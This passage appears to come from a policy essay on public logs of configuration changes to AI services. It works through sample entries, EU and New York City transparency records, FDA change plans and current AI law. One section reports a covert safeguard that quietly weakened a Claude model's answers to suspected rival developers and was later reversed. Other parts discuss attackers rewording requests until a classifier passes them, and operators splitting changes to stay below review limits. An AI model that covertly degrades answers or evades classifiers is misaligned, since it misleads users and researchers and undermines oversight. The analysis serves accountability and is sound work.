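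Much of what a summary can contain depends on which prompts the operator uses. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values produced no confirmed differences. Prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and things produced about ten, which showed that the model had become vaguer and somewhat less accurate. An operator that used only the prompts about personality and values could honestly have reported that it found no differences.

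A general sample is likely to miss rare behaviour. If a change affects one request in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one. Kempf and colleagues' tools succeeded with a harmful-advice model on a behaviour that appeared in only 17 of 500 test prompts (3.4%). A summary is therefore good evidence of how typical answers changed, but much weaker evidence that no dangerous change occurred.

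### Predictions that can fail

An operator can also commit in advance to what a change should affect. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose this for updates to a model's weights. Before training, the developer specifies which inputs the update should affect and publishes a hash of the specification. After training, it runs the old and new models on the same traffic. Any changed decision on an input outside the specification counts as leakage, whether the new decision is better or worse. The developer needs no answer key because it only compares the two models' decisions.

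The tested declarations were mostly wrong. When models were trained on a subject such as medicine, or on a new policy, only 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. After the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy outside the declared area moved by at most 1.3 points, even though 7 to 13% of decisions there switched between right and wrong. A developer who had written "affects only medical questions" would have been wrong about most of the changed decisions, and an ordinary evaluation of average accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

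The declarations became much more accurate when the new model was also trained to repeat the old one's decisions on a range of other prompts. Showing that leakage was below 5% then took between a few hundred and a few thousand requests. This worked for decisions such as a choice among options. In open-ended chat, however, processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21% of an unchanged model's answers, so no update could meet the standard.

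Entry A changes a prompt, but its operator could use the same idea. The operator could predict that the 150-word limit will not change which requests the service refuses, and a verifier could count the exceptions. The operator could not credibly promise that answers already under 150 words will stay the same, because many would vary even without the limit.

Here are three invented versions of what the operator might add to entry A.

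| Addition | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague reason | "Improves the user experience." |
| Tested summary | "On 500 new medical questions, the typical answer fell from 310 words to 120. The share that said when to see a doctor fell from 64% to 58%." |
| Prediction | "In weekly tests until 1 June, at least 55% of medical answers will say when to see a doctor. If the share falls below that, we will remove the line." |

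The vague reason would fit removing a word limit as well as adding one. Readers learn from the summary about a six-point loss they might not have expected from the diff, and a clinic can decide whether that loss matters to it. The prediction also commits the operator to an expected result for the coming weeks, when other changes may interact with the word limit. Readers don't have to trust the operator's judgement on the day of the change, because they can later compare it with the results.

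A prediction is useful only if it would probably fail when something is wrong. "Answers will be shorter" would come true whether or not the limit did harm, so its success would have a likelihood ratio for harm of about 1. If the prediction about medical answers would hold after 95% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones, its success would have a ratio of 0.21, the same as a clean result from the paired test of 865 questions.

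Predictions also build up a record. If an operator says it is 90% sure each time and 36 of its first 40 predictions come true, readers have good reason to believe the next one. If only 24 come true, they know to discount it. Readers can't score rationales this way, because a rationale like "improves the user experience" gives them no specific outcome to check.

The operator still has to predict something that matters to users. In March 2026, Anthropic could have predicted that most Claude Code users would keep the medium effort setting. The prediction would have come true, and the company would still have reversed the change five weeks later.

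## How configuration logging becomes empty compliance

Few operators would volunteer a prediction as testable as the one about medical answers. If a law required them only to log each change, they could comply while disclosing much less. Empty compliance means meeting the duty to log while leaving readers no better able to judge the service. The log's fields are filled in, but the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for every claim that readers care about.

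### How entries lose their content

The easiest way to keep a log that complies but tells readers little is to put stock wording, such as "performance and reliability improvements", beside every new build. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an engineer who reuses a sentence the company's lawyers have approved takes less risk than one who writes a new one.

Broad categories have a similar effect. Suppose a form offers "safety", "performance" and "other". Entry B, which raises the refusal classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70, belongs under "safety". So does a change that lowers the threshold to 0.30, although it has the opposite effect on users.

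An operator can also log too much. If it records every automatic restart and routine setting, it might publish 400 entries a day, or 146,000 a year. Reading a year's entries at two minutes each would take almost 4,900 hours, nearly a year of full-time work for three people.

An operator can keep a change below a legal limit by splitting it. If the rules require an evaluation whenever a threshold moves by 0.05 or more, the operator can make the change in entry B in 20 steps of 0.01 without triggering that requirement. Readers can add up these steps, but they couldn't add up 20 changes logged only as hashes. Splitting is weak evidence of evasion, though, because engineers also release changes in small steps to make faults easier to trace.

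Discretion over what counts as a "material" change is more damaging, even when the operator is honest. Anthropic's engineers could sincerely have called the 25-word limit for Claude Code immaterial and logged nothing, because their tests had found no problem. A materiality rule tends to exclude changes that do unexpected harm, which are the ones users most need a record of. Current practice is close to this, since most providers in Abraham and Bucknall's Scorecard don't document changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

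The last mechanism is that operators face no consequences for useless entries. A careful entry takes staff time and may give a journalist or a plaintiff something to use against the operator. If nobody rejects useless entries, the operator has little reason to write better ones.

### Stated reasons in the EU's database

The European Union has tested such a record on a large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, hides a product or suspends an account must give a "clear and specific" statement of its reasons. Since September 2023, the largest platforms have also had to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

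*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) compared the database's form with the law and analysed all 131 million statements that platforms submitted between 19 and 28 November 2023. The form had 33 fields about the decision. Eight were always mandatory, eleven were mandatory under certain conditions, eight were optional, and the instructions were unclear about the other six. Only one of the mandatory fields allowed free text, with up to 5,000 characters for the facts behind the decision.

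| Platform | What it wrote in the field for facts |
|---|---|
| Google Shopping | One standard paragraph in 99.5% of statements |
| TikTok | "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations", in 98.5% |
| Facebook and Instagram | Two different sentences each, one for content and one for accounts |
| AliExpress | Often specific, such as a wrongly chosen brand name |

Google Shopping submitted more than half of all the statements, so its paragraph appeared about 68 million times in ten days. The paragraph listed the kinds of information Google considers, such as product data and a merchant's history, and could have applied to almost any decision. The field for the rule the seller had broken was more useful. In 37% of cases it named a promotional overlay on the product's picture, which a seller could fix. Facebook made even that field nearly uninformative by citing the same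 section of its terms of service every time.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covers a longer period but fewer platforms. It analyses all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compares them with reports the same companies published separately. Five of the eight most often gave "scope of platform service" as the reason, a category that includes nudity, age limits, language requirements and forbidden goods. Pinterest and LinkedIn described the type of content as "other" in every statement. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, and the keyword was always "other", because the company had not finished matching its own categories to the Commission's.

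Some entries were probably wrong as well as vague. X described 99.8% of the content it moderated as "synthetic media", a category meant for material such as AI-generated images. It also reported that it never used automation and always acted on the day the content appeared. Meta reported separately that Facebook had removed about 94% of the relevant content automatically, but none of Facebook's statements recorded a fully automated decision. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the two accounts are consistent only if readers ignore the difference between full and partial automation.

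The form was partly to blame, since it did not always fit how the platforms worked. Both studies also describe the database's first few months. In February 2024 the duty extended to smaller platforms, and in November that year the Commission adopted common templates for platforms' transparency reports and planned to align the database with them. Better categories should reduce the number of entries marked "other", but companies could still paste the same paragraph into a text field.

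The database resembles a configuration log in that the regulated company writes each public entry in set fields. But platforms were submitting about 13 million statements a day, each about one item or account, whereas an operator might make a few hundred or a few thousand configuration changes a year, each affecting many users. The operator therefore has far less excuse for using a template. However, someone whose post disappears knows what it said and can judge whether the stated reason makes sense, while no single user can check a description of a new serving build that way.

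### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires far fewer records. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote has had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

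In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance if its score counts for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a report might use no such software, might consider its software outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can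 count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, perhaps partly because employers kept worse results private. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have reason to withhold a bad ratio because it could help someone sue them, while the fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. Even employers that publish need not act on an audit's outcome, according to the city's guidance as reported in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

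A later and larger study found less flattering results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. Some employers do therefore publish bad news. But many of the audits were hard to interpret:

- 86% did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.
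- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where audits gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question.
- Some auditors tested the software with invented data, and in at least one case they produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores will show little bias however biased the real tool is.

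The rules allow much of this. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Gerchick and colleagues also had trouble following changes over time. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Without a version number for the software, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor had altered the tool or because different people had applied.

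Official enforcement did little to improve the records. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

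The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. If enforcement becomes stricter, New York will be a useful test of whether a real risk of penalties improves the records.

A configuration log would prevent some of New York's problems. Readers could detect an overwritten entry from its hash, and attestation could expose a build the operator ran without logging. Neither would help determine how much weight a manager gives to a score. Null compliance would return if the duty to log covered only "material" changes, because after a month with no entries, readers could not tell whether the operator had changed nothing or had made forty changes and judged them all immaterial.

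### Michael Power and Lauren Edelman

Scholars described similar failures long before anyone proposed logging AI services. In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power asked why auditing had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities despite little evidence of how well it worked. He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's systems of control instead of its work. They might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors without finding out how often its surgeons make them. The organization then has to produce documents that auditors know how to check.

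Power called such audits "rituals of verification". They comfort outsiders because somebody has followed an accepted procedure, whether or not that procedure would detect a failure. When an audit misses a failure, people usually demand more auditing. He described two ways organizations respond to audits. In "decoupling", a separate office satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before. In "colonization", the demands of the audit change the work. With configuration logs, decoupling would mean that compliance staff write the entries after the engineers have moved on to other work. Colonization might mean that engineers postpone a useful fix because the entry would take too long to write.

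In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination at work but left open what would count as compliance. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These could show a commitment to the law whether or not the employer changed whom it hired or promoted. In later work, including *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they were effective, and that employers thereby helped decide what the law required of them. She did not claim that the structures were always empty, and some employers used them to make real changes.

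If Power is right, the danger is that a log will reassure the public more than its contents justify. If Edelman is right, the danger is that operators will gradually decide which changes count as "material", and a court may one day accept the existence of a log as proof that an operator took care.

New York offers some evidence for Power's concern. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not appear to show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Edelman's concern is harder to test, because courts have had few chances to consider configuration logs.

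### The case against mandatory logging

These mechanisms and examples support an argument against making operators keep a log at all:

1. An informative entry costs the operator something, such as staff time, embarrassment or a lawsuit, while an empty one costs it almost nothing.
2. A regulator can easily check that an entry exists, but not that it is informative.
3. Operators will therefore write the emptiest entries that the regulator accepts.
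4. Empty entries do harm, because they waste effort and reassure people without good reason.
5. Mandatory logging will therefore do more harm than good.

The first two premises are strong for written reasons but much weaker for the technical parts of an entry, because software can produce a diff or a hash automatically and a regulator's computer can check it. Even with prose, the Comptroller's auditors found problems that a regulator had missed by reading more carefully than the regulator did, so the difficulty is partly one of effort and skill.

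The third premise is a tendency with exceptions. AliExpress wrote specific explanations while Facebook did not, and half of New York's published audits contained a result that could embarrass the employer. On the fourth premise, the vendor's claim about bias shows that false reassurance happens, but nobody seems to have measured how many people such claims mislead or whether a log would displace better oversight.

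The argument also assumes that an entry that is useless on the day it appears will stay useless. Defenders of logging reply that such an entry can later help date a fault, prevent the operator from denying what it did, and let a regulator check a random sample. Even Entry C, which contains only a date and two hashes, can serve all three purposes, but only if the operator has kept material that the entry does not contain.

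### Dating a fault after an incident

Suppose the operator installs the new build in entry C on a Tuesday and complaints begin that Thursday. Suppose also that a faulty build leads to complaints within two days 80% of the time, and that complaints with another cause are equally likely to start on any day of a 30-day month. Complaints with another cause would then start within those two days about 7% of the time, so the timing gives a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of the new build being the cause. A verifier who had given this build a 10% chance of being the cause should now raise that to 57%, based on the logged date and without being able to read the hash.

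*The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* gives the example of a public agency that tests a model on a Friday and gets materially different answers the following Monday. The provider might have changed the model, its safety policy or its access to tools. The answers might also vary by chance, or the agency's test might be flawed. The agency can investigate which explanation is right only if it has a dated record of changes and has saved its own test.

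Timing can also point to the wrong change, or to only part of the cause. For instance, the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 made Anthropic's routing fault much worse but did not start it.

An investigator can confirm a suspicion only by running the same requests on the old and new builds. If the fault appeared somewhere in a series of 16 builds, the investigator can test one in the middle, see which half contains the change, and repeat with that half, finding the change in four tests. A series of 100 builds takes at most seven. Intermittent faults need more work. If a fault affects 0.8% of conversations, each test needs about 570 conversations to have a 99% chance of showing it at least once.

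None of this is possible if the operator has kept only the hashes, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The operator must have kept every build, along with the weights, prompts, classifiers and settings used with it. Storing 36 builds a year at 20 gigabytes each would take 720 gigabytes, which is trivial for a large company. The hardware and the failed requests are harder to keep. Some faults appear only on certain processors, which the operator may have replaced. Investigators also need examples of requests that went wrong, but privacy rules may require the operator to delete them, so users who report a fault should save their own copies.

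### Holding an operator to its record

Once entry C is in an append-only log, the operator can't credibly claim that its software stayed the same that week. An employer in New York that replaces last year's audit at the same web address leaves no such record unless somebody saved a copy.

The operator can still claim that the new build only fixed a crash, and the hash can't disprove it. To check the claim, an investigator needs the build itself. If the operator has to hand it over, the hash prevents it from substituting a harmless file, but if it has deleted the build, nobody can disprove its story. A fixed record deters denial only if the operator must keep the files and losing them would hurt it at least as much as revealing them. Otherwise deletion is the sensible choice, much as withholding a bad audit was for some New York employers. Entry A depends much less on what the operator has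 kept, because the log already contains the instruction.

Holding operators accountable for their log entries can also make those entries less informative. An operator that expects lawsuits has reason to write "maintenance" rather than that a test raised doubts about a build, because the more specific entry would later prove that it knew about those doubts.

### Checking a sample of entries

A regulator can find out whether an operator generally keeps proper records without reading the whole log. If 5% of the entries are defective, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, whether the log has a thousand entries or a billion. Sampling is much worse at finding rare harm. If one change in 1,000 is dangerous, the same sample has only about a 6% chance of including a dangerous change, so it would probably miss the operator's worst mistake.

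When entries are machine-readable, a computer can also examine all of them at once. Someone reading a single statement from X might have seen nothing odd about the company removing a piece of synthetic media on the day it appeared. The pattern looked implausible only when Trujillo and colleagues counted the whole set. Kaushal and colleagues could likewise measure how often platforms repeated a template, because the database kept that text in its own field. By contrast, the researchers in New York had to extract figures from PDFs and web pages, sometimes by hand, before they could compare anything.

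A computer can check the dates on entries like C and confirm that no one has altered the log. It can also spot odd patterns, such as a burst of new builds just after an evaluation. But a random sample of 60 such entries is only 60 pairs of unreadable hashes. To judge them, a regulator must be able to demand the builds, source code, test results and reasons behind each one. Because the operator can't know which entries the regulator will choose, it has to keep these documents for all of them. It also has to lock their contents when it logs each change, for instance by logging a hash of each document. Otherwise its staff could write a careful justification after learning which entries were in the sample.

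The regulator also needs staff who can judge what it receives. According to DLA Piper, New York City's department neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when it reviewed 32 bias audits.

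## What an informative entry would contain, and what may stay confidential

A regulator that samples a configuration log has to ask the operator for the test results and reasons behind each entry. The operator could attach most of this on the day of the change. It can decide what to attach by starting with the question that the entry alone doesn't answer.

For a prompt change, readers need the full prompt and a test of it with and without the new line. For a threshold change, they need both error rates before and after the change, and the version of the classifier that produces the scores. For a new build, the operator should add a record of how it made the build and a comparison of the old and new builds' answers.

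The entries below are fuller versions of A, B and C, and all their figures are invented. For each one, the operator has also logged a hash of the exact configuration it tested and is serving.

### Entry A with a test of the new line

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Adds "Keep answers under 150 words." as line 12 of the system prompt. Full prompt attached, before and after |
| Reason | "People using phones told us that our answers were too long." |
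| Test | 500 medical questions, each asked with and without the line |
| Typical length | 310 words → 120 words |
| Answers that say when to see a doctor | 320 → 290 (50 lost, 20 gained) |
| Same test with a neutral line instead | 320 → 318 (12 lost, 10 gained) |
| Requests for a 1,000-word essay | 38 of 100 answers stopped before 150 words |
| Not tested | Programming tasks, languages other than English |
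| Prediction | At least 55% of medical answers will say when to see a doctor in every weekly test until 1 June |

A verifier can now conclude that the line made medical answers much shorter and advice about seeing a doctor less common. That advice appeared six percentage points less often, though allowing for chance, the true drop could be anywhere from about three to nine points. The neutral line had almost no effect, so the instruction itself probably caused the drop. Someone who wants long essays also learns that the service will sometimes ignore that request.

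The "not tested" field is as useful as some of the results. The 25-word limit in Claude Code harmed programming work, and an operator that tested only medical questions would have missed it. If the entry lists programming as not tested, a programmer who reads it knows to run a test before relying on the service.

If a change adds several lines, the operator should test them together and then test them again with each one removed in turn, so five new lines would take six comparisons. When the operator changes the model, it should repeat the tests for the most important lines.

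### Entry B with both error rates

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold for blocking a request, 0.50 → 0.70 |
| Classifier | Hash c2d8…, unchanged |
| Definition of "harmful" | Version 14 of the rules, unchanged |
| Ordinary harmless requests blocked | 500 of 50,000 → 100 of 50,000 |
| Harmless biology questions blocked | 440 of 2,000 → 120 of 2,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 of 1,000 → 120 of 1,000 |
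| Newly missed requests that got a harmful answer | 21 of 70 (19 moderate, 2 severe) |
| Source of the harmful requests | Outside testers, in March. No new attacks tried since |

The higher threshold lets seven more in every 100 of these harmful requests past the classifier. The model declines about five of those seven, so only about two in 100 requests lead to a harmful answer that the service would previously have blocked. Biology students benefit most, since the service used to block 22% of their harmless questions and now blocks 6%.

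Readers can now debate the substance of the change. A regulator, for example, might object to the two severe answers and ask the operator to keep the old threshold for the subjects those answers covered. But readers still can't tell from the entry how many harmful requests arrive each day, or how well the classifier would handle attacks invented since March.

### Entry C with provenance and a regression test

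| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Builds | 9f3c… → 41ab…. The operator will keep both until October 2028 |
| Provenance | Signed record of source version, compiler and libraries. Only the code that groups requests into batches changed |
| Rebuild | An outside auditor compiled the source and got 41ab… |
| Answers in a repeatable mode, 10,000 requests on each type of chip | Identical on two types. 14 differed on the third |
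| Coding suite, normal mode | 606 of 865 → 602 of 865 (30 lost, 26 gained) |
| Rule for passing, logged a week earlier | The test must exclude a loss of three points or more |
| Data that the service stores | No change, according to the auditor, who read the source |
| Not tested | Conversations left idle for over an hour |

The bare hash had a likelihood ratio of 1 for every claim about harm, but this version is strong evidence against one harm, a three-point drop in the coding score. The score fell by half a point, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.2. A build that really lowered the score by three points would pass the test only 2.5% of the time, while one that left it unchanged would pass about 93% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.03. A verifier who had put the chance of such a drop at 2% should lower it to less than 0.1%.

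The verifier can use the 14 answers that differed to decide where to look next. The differences might come from harmless rounding or be the first sign of a fault on one type of chip, and someone can read all 14 answers in an afternoon. The auditor's statement about stored data covers what comparing answers could not reveal.

### Three triggers for disclosure and testing

Producing this much evidence for every change would be wasteful. But the operator can't rely on the length of the diff or its own sense of what is "material" to decide which changes need it, since both predict harm poorly.

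Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
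| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, search sources, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger requires no judgement about importance. Entries A and B would both set it off, even if the operator believed nobody would notice the change. An operator could measure drift by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists from before and after the change. This would detect a change in typical answers but would not show whether they had become better or worse.

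Abraham and Bucknall stress that their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They leave open how to calibrate drift and which behaviours matter. They expect operators to resist fixed limits, which would cost money and reduce their freedom to make quiet updates. Their list of components omits serving software, so Entry C might not activate the component trigger. A regulator that adopted the scheme should add serving builds by name.

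The size of a measured change also doesn't fully indicate its risk. An operator that adjusts a classifier for weapons questions should provide both error rates even if general tests show no drift, because those tests contain few or no weapons questions. For a change in greeting style, the diff and a quick automated test would usually be enough.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets medical device manufacturers agree with it on the tests for a change before they make the change. The FDA reviews many devices before sale, and a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application, which slows updates to AI software. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without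 applying again.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for AI software contain the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. In an earlier version of the guidance, FDA (2024) explained that the methods include acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and that the impact assessment weighs benefits against risks and describes how to reduce the risks. Developers must keep test data out of training and should generally collect it from several sites that did not supply training data.

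Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 92% of tumours in a test set from three other hospitals. If the retrained version finds 91%, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't lower the limit to 90% after seeing the result, because changes must follow the plan that the FDA authorized, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in a summary for lawyers.

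The FDA also prevents a series of small updates from gradually changing the standard that new devices are compared with. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan.

An AI operator could log a similar plan. In January it might write that the threshold in entry B may move between 0.40 and 0.75, as long as the classifier misses fewer than 13% of a fixed set of harmful requests. The move to 0.70, with 12% missed, would comply, so the operator could publish a short entry with the results and a reference to the plan. A move to 0.80 would require a new evaluation and a fuller explanation. Readers would know months ahead which changes to expect and what limits the operator had set.

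The comparison with medicine has limits. The FDA reviews a device's plan, while an AI operator might write its own plan with very lenient terms. It is also much easier to agree on a test for a tumour detector, which has a single purpose, than for a chatbot that people use for homework, legal questions and companionship.

Few manufacturers use these plans, even though a plan saves them an application. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers could not say why so few manufacturers use the plans. One possible reason is that a plan covers only changes a company can foresee.

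### What the law requires after release

AI laws are much less specific about changes. Abraham and Bucknall find that European rules rely on terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without tying them to a measurable shift in behaviour.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for general-purpose models. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists duties for high-risk systems that include detailed technical documentation and continuous record-keeping. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change that the provider planned in the original assessment doesn't count as substantial, so this rule resembles the FDA's. The high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027.

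Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date, but they give it to the authorities and to businesses that build on the model, not to the public. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, they also keep old versions for ten years. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must update their safety report to the EU's AI Office if a change, such as access to new tools, materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The European Commission has suggested a numerical threshold for substantial modifications, but a new system prompt uses no training compute, and according to Abraham and Bucknall the threshold is based on computing power and mainly concerns fine-tuning.

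California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a new threshold or serving build probably wouldn't count. If a large developer materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to explain a change to a classifier.

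Federal agencies can demand more as customers. In an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, the White House budget office advised them to seek contract terms requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. The notice would go to the agency, and whether it covered a change to a single line of a prompt would depend on the contract.

None of these rules clearly requires an operator to tell the public about a change like the one in entry A, B or C.

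### The hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Operators have a serious objection to publishing more because attackers and competitors can also read a public log. In June 2026, Anthropic acted on a similar concern by hiding a safeguard from the users it affected.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, users could see when its biology and cyber classifiers had acted. Another safeguard covered work on building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the original system card, a report on the model's safety, stated that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". When it acted, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

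*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a passage on how Anthropic could weaken the model's responses. It could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", or apply a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the service would be weakening its responses to roughly 30% of their requests.

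Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals that might have weaker safety measures. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that the companies it most needed to stop were also the most likely to ignore that ban.

The company had disclosed all this on page 13 of a 319-page document, and people noticed within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source developers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Critics told Understanding AI or wrote publicly that hidden restrictions would interfere with academic research and benchmarking. A researcher who tried to measure Fable 5's skill at designing training systems might have measured the effect of the safeguard instead.

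Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. From that week, users would see each time the service passed a request to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

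The technical argument is reasonable. An attacker who sees every refusal can keep rewording a request until a version gets through. To prevent that, the operator may have to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new safeguards.

But hiding a safeguard makes each false positive worse. A user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may use it without realizing they should rephrase the question or try another service, as they could after a visible refusal. Users also can't report false positives they can't see, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked that there were "very few". An AI company with skilled evaluators might well have discovered the weakening by comparing answers, but a student probably couldn't have.

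Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the reversal in a changelog entry dated 11 June. Anthropic writes there that it updated the safeguard's behaviour and description, and that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. The entry leaves out the fact that the earlier version was invisible. Anthropic also replaced the original passage, so a reader who wants its exact wording has to find an old copy or someone else's quotation. An append-only log with a diff would have kept the original wording.

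### What can stay secret

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard existed and what it did, but not when it acted or how it detected requests. The public reaction shows how much outsiders can learn from a plain description of a safeguard's effect, even if they don't know how it works. An operator can reasonably keep the detection method secret, but users need to know when the service has weakened or blocked their own answers.

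The operator might worry about publishing the 0.70 threshold in entry B. The number is of little use to an attacker who can't see the classifier's scores, but someone with a copy of the classifier could privately reword a request until it scored below 0.70. The detailed rules and the harmful requests that got through would be far more useful to attackers. A competitor would also gain more from the rules and test questions than from a threshold that applies only to another operator's classifier.

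An operator can withhold such details in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | What the public can conclude | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish error rates, keep the threshold private | How both kinds of error changed on the tests described | A rough idea of how often known attacks work |
| Show everything to an auditor only | Whether the auditor objected | Very little, unless the material leaks |
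| Log a sealed commitment and open it later | Nothing about behaviour at first, then the full change | Nothing until the operator opens it |

Most readers would learn more from the classifier's error rates than from its threshold, but the operator should be careful about how finely it breaks those rates down. If it reported that the classifier misses 3% of requests about one class of weapon and 25% of those about another, attackers would know to focus on the second. The operator could publish the average and give the breakdown to an auditor.

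Outsiders can check a published false positive rate by sending harmless requests, if the operator's terms allow it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark a service in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the operator.

An auditor with full access can read the rules and the missed requests, and can conclude nearly as much as the operator's staff. The public learns only the auditor's verdict, and how informative that is depends on how often the auditor objects. Suppose one auditor objects to 60% of harmful changes and 2% of harmless ones. If it doesn't object to a change, the likelihood ratio for harm is about 0.41, which is mildly reassuring. If another auditor objects to only 5% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones, the ratio when it doesn't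 object is about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. Auditors should publish how many changes they have reviewed, how many they objected to, and ideally the error rates they measured.

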